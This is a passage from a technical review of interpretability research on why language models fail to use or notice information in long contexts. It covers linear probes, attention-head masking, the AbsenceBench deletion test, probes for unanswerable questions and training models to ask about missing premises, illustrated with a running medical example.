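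### Passages that a model locates and does not use

A language model can take in the relevant passage of a long text and still answer wrongly. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* with two models that are now old, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They gave the models lists of 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the right pair's place in the list from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. At some layer the probe was nearly perfect, even on prompts where the model gave a wrong identifier or said the needed one wasn't in the list.

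The last position can contain the pair's place in the list only if attention heads moved that information there. So in these cases attention had retrieved at least some information about the pair, and the failure came later. With 30 documents in place of the identifiers, the pattern was similar but weaker. The probe at the best layer was always more accurate than the model's answers. When the right document was in the middle of the list, probes could locate it only at later layers, and their accuracy fell again after the peak. With 35 to 50 documents, the models also answered less accurately when the right document was in a place that probes could identify only at a later layer.

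The paper's subtitle, "When Transformers Know but Don't Tell", suggests more than the probes establish. The probes decoded where the pair was, not what it contained, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and answering from it are different abilities. Similarly, the medical model could have a hidden state that marks page 3 as relevant to the question without encoding kidney disease. Lu and colleagues also didn't intervene on the directions that the probes read, so the model may have encoded the pair's location without using it.

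The same pattern appears in Gollapudi and colleagues' newer retrieval model, where some attention heads identified the right document more often than the model's output did.

### Turning attention up and down

A model can attend more to a passage without using it better. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, raised attention by changing only the letter case of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, putting the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised average attention to the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals (lIkE tHiS) raised attention more, by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, alternating capitals lowered accuracy by up to 13.96 points.

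This is probably because unusual spelling breaks words into odd tokens, which stand out and are hard to read, so the experiment changed more than attention. The gain from capitals also depended on the researchers already knowing where the answer was and, in effect, pointing to it. A doctor who knew to capitalise the kidney line wouldn't need the model to find it. The study's two text-only reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, barely responded to letter case.

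Researchers have also disabled attention heads that seem to fetch information. To find these heads, they hide a sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask the model for it. A head scores a point when its largest weight falls on the token in the hidden sentence that the model is generating. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) compared these retrieval heads with "transition" heads, whose largest weight falls on a word that the model is translating. They masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, in five languages.

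| Masked heads | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 29.3 |
| 25 random heads | 36.1 | 25.5 |
| 25 retrieval heads | 28.8 | 12.1 |
| 25 transition heads | 17.9 | 8.6 |

The questions and answers were in the same language, so the transition heads mattered even where the task required no translation. Llama in Chinese was an exception, and lost more from masking the retrieval heads. Attention weights were clearly a good guide to which heads the models depended on. They are a worse guide to whether a model used a particular passage, because masking a head disables it for the whole text, including the model's own reasoning. Patel and colleagues also found that masking transition heads made the models' writing less coherent.

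Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used the same kind of masking to improve models. They trained each model to prefer its normal responses over those it gave with its retrieval heads disabled. On HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score at 128,000 tokens from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when the disabled heads were chosen at random. Summarisation improved most, but about as much with random heads. The advantage over random heads came mainly from ranking passages, where the score rose from 13.7 to 18.2 but fell to 10.8 with random heads. Qwen3-8B improved only from 44.7 to 45.6, slightly less than with random heads (45.9).

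Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to Llama concentrating retrieval in a few heads while Qwen3 spreads it over more. This matters when reading a map because the score counts only a head's largest weight. If many heads each gave the kidney line a moderate weight, none would score for it, although together they might carry its information into the answer.

### Hidden from the model, or only from the reader

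Little or no measured attention to the kidney line can therefore mean different things. To find out which, an investigator could replace "kidney disease" on page 3 with "healthy kidneys" and run the model again.

If the probabilities of the drugs change, the model used the line and the map was misleading. The information may have travelled through heads that the investigator left out, or through a position lower on page 3. A misleading map is more likely with a reasoning model, because the model might attend to the line while writing its third sentence of reasoning and then attend only to that sentence when it names the drug. A map drawn at the drug's name would then show no attention to page 3, even though the line determined the answer.

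If the probabilities stay the same, the next step is to look at the hidden states from which the model produces the answer. These will nearly always differ a little between the two versions, so the useful test is whether a simple probe, trained on other patients' notes, can tell them apart. If it can, the information reached these states but the model didn't use it, much as in the experiment with the identifiers. A person reading the attention map would have missed the line because attention was concentrated elsewhere, but the model would still have represented it, and a different prompt or further training might lead the model to use it.

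Concentrated attention keeps the line's information from the model only if the weights are tiny along every route from the line to the answer, or if the system evicted the line from memory before any head copied it. The probe should then fail at every layer and position it tries near the answer. Dilution in a very long text could cause this loss, particularly if the query matches the line poorly, as it might with "eGFR 25". None of the experiments above shows a complete loss.

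The attention map is even less useful for information missing from the input, such as a line the clerk deleted or a test nobody ordered, because it has no column for a missing token. When a head finds no match and puts its weight on the first token, that weight looks the same as the weight from a head that wasn't searching for anything.

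## Tests in which text is deleted and the model must say what is gone

Fu and colleagues built AbsenceBench to test directly whether models can identify deleted text. The setting is easy because the model gets the complete text followed by the cut version and must list the missing lines. A simple program could do this in time proportional to the length of the text, yet the leading models of early 2025 made many mistakes.

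### What the models had to do

The test has 4,302 items, which are poems, number sequences and code changes. The poems come from Project Gutenberg and are each 100 to 1,000 lines long. The 1,200 number sequences have a fixed step of 1, 4, 7 or 13 and run in ascending, descending or random order. The code changes come from GitHub pull requests, each with 10 to 200 changed lines. The second version of each item is missing about 10% of the lines or numbers. Items average 5,000 tokens.

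In one item, the original includes the numbers 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137, and the copy goes 117, 125, 129, 133. The model should name 121. The prompts give each task a plausible setting. For poems, a student recites from memory and asks which lines they missed. For code, a developer has edited a project's history and wants to make sure no changes were lost.

A model could find every missing line by repeating the whole original, so the score also has to penalise extra lines. Fu and colleagues use F1, which is

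F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of missing lines the model names, FP is the number of lines it names that aren't missing, and FN is the number of missing lines it leaves out. If a poem lacks 10 lines and the model names 8 of them plus 4 others, F1 is 16/22, or 0.73. Repeating the whole original when 10% is missing gives only 0.18. Fu and colleagues add up the counts over all items of a type before they calculate the score, which makes it a micro-F1 and gives long poems more weight than short ones.

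They tested 14 models, two of them with extended reasoning ("thinking") both on and off. These are some of the 2025 results, as percentages.

| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
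| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

No model scored above 40.0 on code. Mixtral would have averaged a higher score by repeating every original in full, although it scores perfectly at finding a hidden sentence in a text of the same length. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) presented the results as an example of the "jagged frontier" of language models, whose strengths and weaknesses are often unintuitive.

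Thinking helped a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, though Claude's score on poems fell slightly. It added about 8,000 tokens per item, roughly three times the length of the average original text. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing the text out again to compare the versions.

### Length, scattered gaps and added lines

Fu and colleagues made a second set of items, each missing 0 to 50% of its lines, and tested three models on it. Longer poems were harder, even below 5,000 tokens. Averaged over the three models, length accounted for 55% of the variation in scores on poems, but only 19% on numbers and 8% on code.

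More surprisingly, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the missing lines are then more scattered. If each line is removed independently with probability p, the line before a missing one is still present with probability 1 − p. So nine in ten missing lines start a new gap when p is 10%, but only half do when p is 50%. In a long gap, the model can name one missing line and keep copying from the original, but when gaps are scattered it must stop and find its place again more often.

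Some of this effect may come from the scoring. Suppose a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly names 5% of the lines that are still there. Its F1 is 0.71 when 10% of the lines are missing and 0.86 when half are, because fewer lines remain for it to name by mistake. How scattered the deletions are probably matters too. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) includes a similar test on prose and describes scattered single deletions as hard and large contiguous gaps as easy. Models in that test only have to give the first four words of each missing sentence, so they have less text to copy.

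Fu and colleagues also added lines instead of removing them, at the same rate, to check whether comparing two texts is hard in general. The three models scored about 99.5 on poems, and 97.1 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 92.1 (GPT-4.1-mini) and 86.2 (Llama 4 Maverick) on code. Averaged over poems and code, they scored 56.9 points higher on additions than on deletions.

But the added lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompts included this fact. A model could therefore find them by searching the second text for Harry Potter, without looking at the first. The prompts gave no such hint about the deleted lines. The experiment shows that the models could pick out conspicuous lines on a known topic, but not that they would have noticed an extra line by the same poet.

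### Markers in the gaps

Fu and colleagues then marked each place in the cut version where text was missing. One marker was the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets, and the other was a row of ten underscores. The table gives averages over the three types of text.

| Model | No marker | Ten underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
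| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

The "missing line" marker increased scores by 41.9% on average relative to the scores without it. Claude gained most on code, from 35.7 to 64.9. (For code, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama have identical scores with each marker, 46.8 and 36.5, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

According to Fu and colleagues, the markers help because they supply the key that a deleted line lacks. In their abstract, they call this lack of a key "a fundamental limitation" of transformer attention. In their discussion, they more cautiously call their explanation an initial hypothesis and describe the lack of anything to attend to as "at least one aspect" of the problem.

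*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, is less cautious and treats the marker experiment as having confirmed the explanation. It also points out that nobody could use markers to check a real note for omissions, because knowing where the gap is "would already be the answer". That is a good reason to doubt the confirmation. A marker gives the gap a key, but it also shows the model where text is missing and roughly how much. The model only has to find the line before the marker in the original and copy what comes next. These models were good at ordinary retrieval of this kind, so markers should help regardless of why the gaps were hard to find.

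### Does a gap leave a trace?

Fu and colleagues put the original before the copy in every prompt. The causal mask stops positions in the original from drawing on the copy, so the hidden states at 121 in the original can't encode whether the copy includes 121. The model has to work this out at later positions.

The model could detect the omission while processing the copy. At 117, attention heads called induction heads can find the same number in the original and look up what followed it. They would predict 121, but the copy continues with 125. The mismatch could leave a trace in the hidden state at 125, which, unlike the gap, has a key. When the model writes its answer, it could attend to that trace, find 125 in the original and copy the number before it.

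The model could also search the copy for each number in the original as it answers, and name the ones it can't find. It would need something like the head described earlier, which puts its weight on a default position when it finds no match. Either way, the model needs more steps than it does to recognise a line about Harry Potter. Fu and colleagues may therefore have identified a real difficulty, but their explanation doesn't show that transformers can't overcome it.

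The copy already has a token at every gap. Each line or number is on its own row, so a newline character stands between 117 and 125, and its key is available to every later position. A lack of positions therefore can't explain why models miss the gap. If they miss it, they must have either failed to record anything useful about it nearby or failed to use what they recorded.

A limitation that all the models share cannot explain why some did much better than others. Without markers or thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91.4 on numbers and Qwen2.5-72B scored 45.4. Even with markers, GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 52.1, so a good part of its errors had a cause other than the lack of markers.

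The models may have had little practice, since their training probably included far more questions about what a text contains than about what someone removed from it. Or they may have found the gaps but not stopped copying in time. After a model writes out a missing line, the next line of the original is a natural continuation, even if that line wasn't deleted. A marker would help here too, because it shows the model where to stop.

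Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention or look at hidden states, so their data can't be used to choose between these accounts. They also didn't report error bars, because repeated runs were too expensive. They tried only one other prompt, which put the explanation after the two texts, and Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1. They conclude that instructions work better before the texts. But in both versions, the system prompt already describes the task before the texts appear. The main change was the removal of the label between the two texts that showed where the copy began.

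### Scores since 2025

In June 2026 the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed the same 14 models, with the same four scores at the top. Its ranking therefore dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

A partial replication suggests that the poems and numbers have become easy. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could rebuild published benchmarks from a description. The agent wrote its own code for AbsenceBench and ran Claude 4 Sonnet, a slightly newer model, on 3,278 of the items, once with the original prompts and once with a more generic prompt about omissions.

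| | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 98.6 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 81.1 |
| Generic prompt | 98.6 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

If these scores are right, Claude 4 Sonnet found nearly every line deleted from a poem, even though deleted text has no key to attend to. On code, its main problem seems to have been naming lines that weren't missing. With the original prompts, it named 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 28.7% of the lines it named were missing. It listed an average of 13.1 lines per item, when the correct number was 3.8.

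If 3.8 lines are about a tenth of the changed lines, there were about 38 to choose from. The model left out roughly two thirds of them but almost none of the right ones, so it must have had a lot of information about what was missing. A long list can also be a sign of uncertainty, since a model that had no idea what was missing could list every changed line and score 18. With the generic prompt, the model listed 26.1 lines and did not score much better than that. The original prompt specifically tells the model to consider only insertions and deletions, which apparently matters a great deal.

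This replication calls for caution. In the agent's first full run, the score over all items was 71.3 with the original prompts and 58.6 with the generic one, because the model stopped following instructions on long inputs. The agent then worked in batches of 80, checked the number and order of answers, and repeated some batches. The scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6, a larger difference than the markers made for any model in the original study. A program would also get a perfect score on numbers, so it would be worth confirming that the model answered without running code.

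Benjelloun and colleagues did calculate error bars, by repeatedly resampling the items. The 95% interval for the score on code with the original prompts is 41.8 to 47.4. If the uncertainty in the 2025 scores was similar, the average gains of at least 16 points from the "missing line" marker were too large to be chance, but the 1.6-point gap between Gemini and Claude at the top of the ranking could easily be due to chance.

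### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would be to put the same marker between all the lines of the copy, whether or not anything is missing there. Each gap would then have a conspicuous token, but the markers would not show where the gaps are. If scores rose as much as they did with the original markers, Fu and colleagues would be right about the missing key. A large gain is unlikely, though, since newlines already stand in the same places.

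Researchers could also reverse the order and show the cut version first. The tokens of each missing line would then come after the cut version, so heads at those tokens could search it for a match and fail to find one. The model would be asked which lines the second text adds, and those lines would come from the same poem instead of Harry Potter. If models scored close to 99, deletions would be harder than additions. If their scores stayed low, much of the earlier difference probably came from the hint about the topic.

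Poems with refrains could test whether models detect a deletion by noticing where the copy stops matching the original. When a deleted line and the line after it both begin with "And so", the copy still matches the original for those two words, and the mismatch appears later. Models that rely on the mismatch should miss these deletions more often than others. Researchers could also check in existing answers how often a wrongly named line comes directly after a missing one in the original, which would test whether models copy too far when they list missing lines.

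The most direct test of whether the limitation is fundamental would be to train a small transformer with ordinary softmax attention on the task, using unlimited examples made by deleting lines at random. If it learned to solve new examples almost perfectly, the low scores would have to come from what earlier models had learned, not from the attention mechanism. If it failed despite plenty of data but easily learned to identify added lines, Fu and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

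Researchers could measure attention directly in open models. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) did this for a different failure, in which models miscount repeated words. One suspected cause was that attention collapses onto a few of the words. The study used entropy to measure how evenly attention spread over the list, in a condition where the models failed and in one where they didn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy was 2.13 and 2.12, and the two values were about as close in four other models, so a collapse of attention couldn't explain the failure. However, these values are averages over all layers, which could hide a difference in a few heads.

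Researchers could use AbsenceBench to compare gaps that a model reports with gaps that it misses. They could measure attention from the answer to the first words after each gap, then replace the hidden states at those words with those from a copy of the text without the gap. If the model then stopped naming the missing line, it had been using a trace of the gap at that position.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models may need mechanisms very different from attention. The test could be run on state-space models, which have no keys to attend to and carry a state of fixed size from one token to the next. A low score would be hard to interpret, though, because such a model might fail from no longer having the original text, whether or not it detected the gap. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) recounts earlier work proving that models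 with a fixed-size state can't copy long strings that a two-layer transformer can. A fair comparison would need texts short enough for both kinds of model to repeat without errors.

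## Whether hidden states signal that information is missing

Unlike the models in AbsenceBench, the doctor's model has no complete text to compare with the notes. Researchers usually study whether models can still tell that information is missing by asking them questions that the provided text doesn't answer.

One school maths problem in the GSM8K benchmark is about James, who runs three sprints three times a week, each 60 metres long. The question is how many metres he runs in a week, and the answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Without the sentence about 60 metres, all that follows is that he runs nine times the length of a sprint. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such cases formally. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

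|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

For James, the first set contains only 540 and the second is empty.

Other studies ask the model a question about a passage. If a passage about James doesn't give his age, "How old is James?" has no answer. This is only a presence check, because the question names the missing item. In the sprint problem, the model must first work out that it needs the length of a sprint. The doctor's request for a painkiller is more like the sprint problem, since it doesn't mention kidneys.

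### Probes for unanswerable questions

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) published an early study of this kind, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

Researchers have since found similar signals in newer models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) and *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) trained probes on questions about passages. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used both.

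| Study | Models | Where the probe reads | Result on the type of data it was trained on | Checks against surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heindrich and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Layers 20 and 31, last token | Accuracy about 0.9 (layer 31) | Four other datasets |
| Liu and colleagues | Five reasoning models, 7B to 14B | Attention output at the best layer, averaged over the reasoning | Accuracy mostly above 0.8 by the end | Flawed problems paired with their originals |
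| Lavi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B | A middle layer, just after the question | F1 of 0.84 and 0.82 | Other datasets |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Six models, 8B to 31B | One layer per model, last token of the prompt | AUROC 0.94 to 0.98 | Shuffled labels, a word-based classifier, near-identical pairs, other datasets |

Every study used only two labels, "answerable" and "unanswerable". AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance.

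A probe can score highly by using surface cues. If the two kinds of question come from different sources, for example, it may only learn to tell the sources apart. Kamiński and colleagues therefore gave the same task to a classifier that used only the words in each text. On questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we invented or discovered mathematics, this classifier scored 0.94, so the probe's success there is little evidence that hidden states signal missing information. On maths problems and passages, the probe outscored the classifier by 0.44 to 0.72. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance.

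The hardest comparison used SUM, a dataset that pairs maths problems with minimally edited, unanswerable versions. The word-based classifier scored 0.24, well below chance, probably because it was trained on one problem from many of the pairs and gave the other, nearly identical problem the same label. The probes must therefore use more than vocabulary. However, SUM's edits include unrealistic conditions and unrelated objects as well as deletions, so a probe trained on it may partly respond to flaws in general rather than to missing information.

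The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' probe rose as the models wrote more of their reasoning. Later in its reasoning, a model may already have written that the problem lacks information, so the probe could be detecting the model's own words. Kamiński and colleagues avoided this confound by reading hidden states before the model generated anything. They still obtained an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models both studies used.

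### How far the signal carries over

If a probe detects missing information in general, it should work on datasets it wasn't trained on. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another, and probes trained on one set of passages scored 0.77 to 0.90 on another. When probes were transferred between maths problems and passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 at one choice of layer and from 0.38 to 0.94 at another. It is therefore unclear whether hidden states signal a missing premise and a missing answer in the same way.

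Lavi and colleagues seem to have found much worse transfer for ordinary probes. On passages from unseen datasets, their logistic regression probe's recall, the share of unanswerable questions it detected, fell by an average of 30.2%. But recall, unlike AUROC, depends on the chosen threshold. Their own method used the direction from the average hidden state for answerable questions to the average for unanswerable ones, and its recall fell by only 7.4%. Resetting the threshold for each dataset brought this method's performance close to its original level.

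Kamiński and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used probes to decide whether a model should answer. In two models, probes trained on other types of question flagged 94–99% of maths problems and no SQuAD questions, although they mostly ranked questions within each set better than chance. Hidden states can help rank questions of one type by how likely they are to be unanswerable, but no fixed threshold reliably shows that information is missing. A hospital would have to calibrate such a probe on notes with known gaps before using it on patients' notes.

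Probes trained on single questions transferred even less well to conversations. In 423 conversations where the user revealed a task's details one message at a time, these probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested. Even at their best layers, they usually indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a classifier using only the user's words scored 0.91.

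Lavi and colleagues also added their direction to the hidden state. At sufficient strength, this made models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the direction lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction clearly affects the output, but it may represent the decision to say "unanswerable" rather than the lack of information behind that decision. The prompt had told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and the researchers had chosen the direction that most increased the probability of that word's first token.

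### Predicting a wrong answer

A model's own questions might reveal what information it lacks. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a model partway through a maths problem and had it write a question for a "teacher", usually a copy of the same model. A small neural network then took the final-layer hidden states from before and after the question and predicted how often the model would reach the right answer if it continued several times, without using the teacher's reply.

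The two states together predicted success better than either alone, so writing the question changed the hidden state in an informative way. The predictions had Brier scores (average squared errors) of 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to judge on their own, because always predicting 50% gives 0.25, but always predicting 90% gives 0.09 if the model is right 90% of the time. Better evidence is that the model's final answers were less often right when predictions varied more across several questions from the same point.

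The maths problems included all the information needed to solve them, despite the title. A low prediction could reflect a hard problem or an arithmetic slip, and a model that is likely to fail the sprint problem may need to be told the length of a sprint or may only need to recheck its multiplication. The prediction is a single number, so it can't distinguish these cases. The variation in predictions was also only loosely related to how much the questions differed in wording, and in one model, Olmo-3-7B, the two were practically unrelated.

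Acting on the predictions did not help much either. In their most selective setting, Luo and colleagues intervened in 539 cases, 277 of which the model had originally got wrong. Accuracy over all the cases rose by 0.2 percentage points. It rose by 19.3 points where all five of the model's original answers had been wrong, but fell by 13.8 points where all five had been right.

### Detecting the gap and answering anyway

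Fan and colleagues found that the reasoning models of early 2025 often wrote that a problem seemed unsolvable and then answered it anyway. They removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,246 tokens on average for the incomplete problems and 1,226 for the originals. An automated judge found doubts about solvability in R1's reasoning on 95.5% of the incomplete problems, first appearing at about the second step. Yet R1 abstained on only 16.5% of them. GPT-4o, which doesn't generate long reasoning first, wrote about 200 tokens for either version and abstained on 46.9%.

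Long reasoning doesn't always prevent abstention, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 55.7%, more than any non-reasoning model tested. The rate of doubts would also be more informative if compared with the rate on solvable problems, which reasoning models often second-guess too. Still, R1 expressed doubts about all 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), but abstained on only 6% of them.

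*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and abstention separately. The detection rate is the share of incomplete problems where a judge model finds that the model recognised the gap in its written reasoning. The abstention rate is the share where the model declines to commit to a solution in its final answer. Detection here depends on what the model writes, which may differ from what a probe could read from its hidden states.

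They tested several ways to raise these rates. One was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first. Another was plain reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to complete problems and abstention on incomplete ones. Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to write whether a problem is answerable before it starts solving it.

| | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, detected (%) | Abstained (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, detected (%) | Abstained (%) |
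|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.9 | 21.1 | 45.3 | 18.6 |
| Prompt to check | 72.8 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.7 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 88.7 | 88.5 |

The abstention rate is the detection rate times the share of detected gaps on which the model abstains. For Qwen3, plain reinforcement learning raised that share from 40% to 92%. With the new detection rate and the old share, abstention would have risen only from 21.1% to 27.8%. With the old detection rate and the new share, it would have reached 48.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from acting on detected gaps. (The paper's text gives the new detection rate as 77.8%, but with that figure acting on gaps still accounts for more of the gain.)

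The prompt did slightly better than plain reinforcement learning for Qwen3, so much of the ability was available without training. Judge-Then-Solve almost closed the gap between detection and abstention, partly because its format requires the model to stop after a verdict of "unanswerable". It also lowered Qwen3's accuracy on complete problems from 97.5% to 93.4%, and more than a quarter of the cases of missing information still went undetected.

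### Training models to ask

Abstaining is safer than inventing a number, but the doctor would learn more from a model that asked for a kidney test. Tong, Zhang and colleagues reward models for responses like this in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026). Their scheme would score answers to the incomplete sprint problem as follows.

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing premise | "How long is each sprint?" | 1.0 |
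| Gives a conditional answer | "9x metres, if each sprint is x metres long" | 0.6 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 100 metres per sprint, 900 metres" | −0.3 |
| Invents a number silently | "900 metres" | −1.0 |

A model created the training data by mapping out which premises each solution depended on, changing or removing one of them, and recording the gap. This produced 120,000 incomplete problems. On 274 new problems that people had checked, Qwen3-14B scored 29.2 before any reinforcement learning and 57.2 after this training. It scored 49.4 after training that rewarded "I don't know", and 5.3 after training only on complete problems. The drop from 29.2 to 5.3 supports Fan and colleagues' suspicion that rewarding only correct final answers discourages models from questioning the problem.

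During training, abstention increased quickly, while questions and conditional answers increased gradually. This could be because a model can abstain without identifying what is missing, but needs to identify it to ask a useful question. The published reward depends only on the type of response, so a vague request for more information might earn as much as a question about the length of a sprint. The scores therefore don't measure how often models correctly identified what was missing. Tong and colleagues also used the same categories for training and testing, and didn't examine hidden states.

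A model can ask for missing information at the right time and still use the reply badly. In Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, a simulated user answered the models' questions. When the researchers made Qwen3.5-9B ask whenever it lacked necessary information, and only then, it completed 72.1% of tasks, compared with 76.4% without this intervention. Restating all the user's messages before the final answer raised the completion rate to 83.7%.

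### Whether any signal identifies the missing item

None of these studies shows that hidden states encode which item is missing. Training a probe only to separate answerable from unanswerable questions does not require it to distinguish a missing sprint length from a missing number of days. Probes transfer between similar datasets even though the missing items differ from one question to the next, which suggests a more general signal.

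Hidden states may contain several signals that information is missing. Heindrich and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into a few active features out of many. The best single features for one reading-comprehension dataset reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on it, but their accuracy on other datasets varied. At layer 20, other features worked well for equations with an undefined variable. Different kinds of missing information may therefore activate different features, but this result doesn't show that a feature identifies which particular item is missing.

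Models' written explanations are better evidence that they can identify what is missing. Liu and colleagues asked models to give a reason whenever they abstained. Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the unanswerable problems in SUM and gave a correct reason on 48.2%, or about nine in ten of its abstentions. When the researchers interrupted models that had failed to abstain and asked why the problem was unanswerable, many could also explain why, although they could already tell from the question that something was wrong.

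To correctly explain why it is abstaining, a model must at some point encode what information is missing. But it may encode this only while writing the explanation, after a general signal has already led it to abstain. A probe at the end of the prompt could then detect that something is missing but not what it is.

Tong and colleagues' records of each gap could be used to test this. Researchers could delete the sprint length from some problems and the number of training days from others, then train a probe to identify which is missing and test it on unfamiliar problems. The probe might succeed just by detecting which premises are present and inferring the missing one by elimination. To rule this out, researchers could keep the text without the sprint length but ask how many sprints James runs in a week. The length would still be absent, but the question could be answered without it, so a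 signal for a missing length should disappear. In the original problem, which lacks the sprint length, they could then replace that signal with the one for missing training days. If the model asked how often James trains, even though the text already gives that information, the signal would both identify the missing item and determine what the model asks for.

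## Whether models represent alternatives they did not take

In the last version of the doctor's case, the model recommends one painkiller although a second would be safe for this patient. The recommendation alone doesn't show whether the model compared the two. In an example from *Before the Choice*, an agent that turns left at a junction may have weighed both paths or followed a stored habit.

Saying that the model "considered" the second drug could mean at least four things. The drug is *possible* if the model gives its name some probability, and *encoded* if the hidden states represent it before the model answers. It is *worked through* if the model computed its consequences, such as its effect on this patient's kidneys, and *used* if it played a part in the choice of the first drug.

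Each of these needs its own evidence. A model could take the second drug into account without working out whether it is safe, by comparing two general scores that it learned in training. It could also work out that the second drug is safe and then ignore the result.

### Every answer is possible

The softmax that produces the output gives every token a probability above zero, just as attention gives every visible token some weight. The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the text before it:

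P(w₁…wₙ | notes) = Πᵢ P(wᵢ | notes, w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the product of those probabilities, which is the probability of the whole sequence, is also positive. Even a token that scores 20 below the top one gets up to two billionths of the probability. The second painkiller is therefore possible, but this does not distinguish it from answers such as "cyanide" or "doorknob", which are possible too.

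A high probability is more informative, but it doesn't imply that the model compared the options. A model might give the second drug 30% because about 30% of similar notes in its training data ended with that drug. The model also assigns probabilities to tokens rather than options. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug and split its probability, while "I recommend" could begin a recommendation for either painkiller.

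In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) found that the probability of a model's final answer rose abruptly at similar layers whether that answer was right or wrong. They studied five models on 11 datasets, treating wrong answers as the more uncertain ones, and used the tuned lens, which translates the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities. The result gives little sign that models use extra layers to compare alternatives when they are uncertain, although Kim and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models may process uncertainty differently. But models can be confidently wrong, and the probability of the final answer wouldn't show whether a model also represented a rival answer.

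### The path a model did not choose

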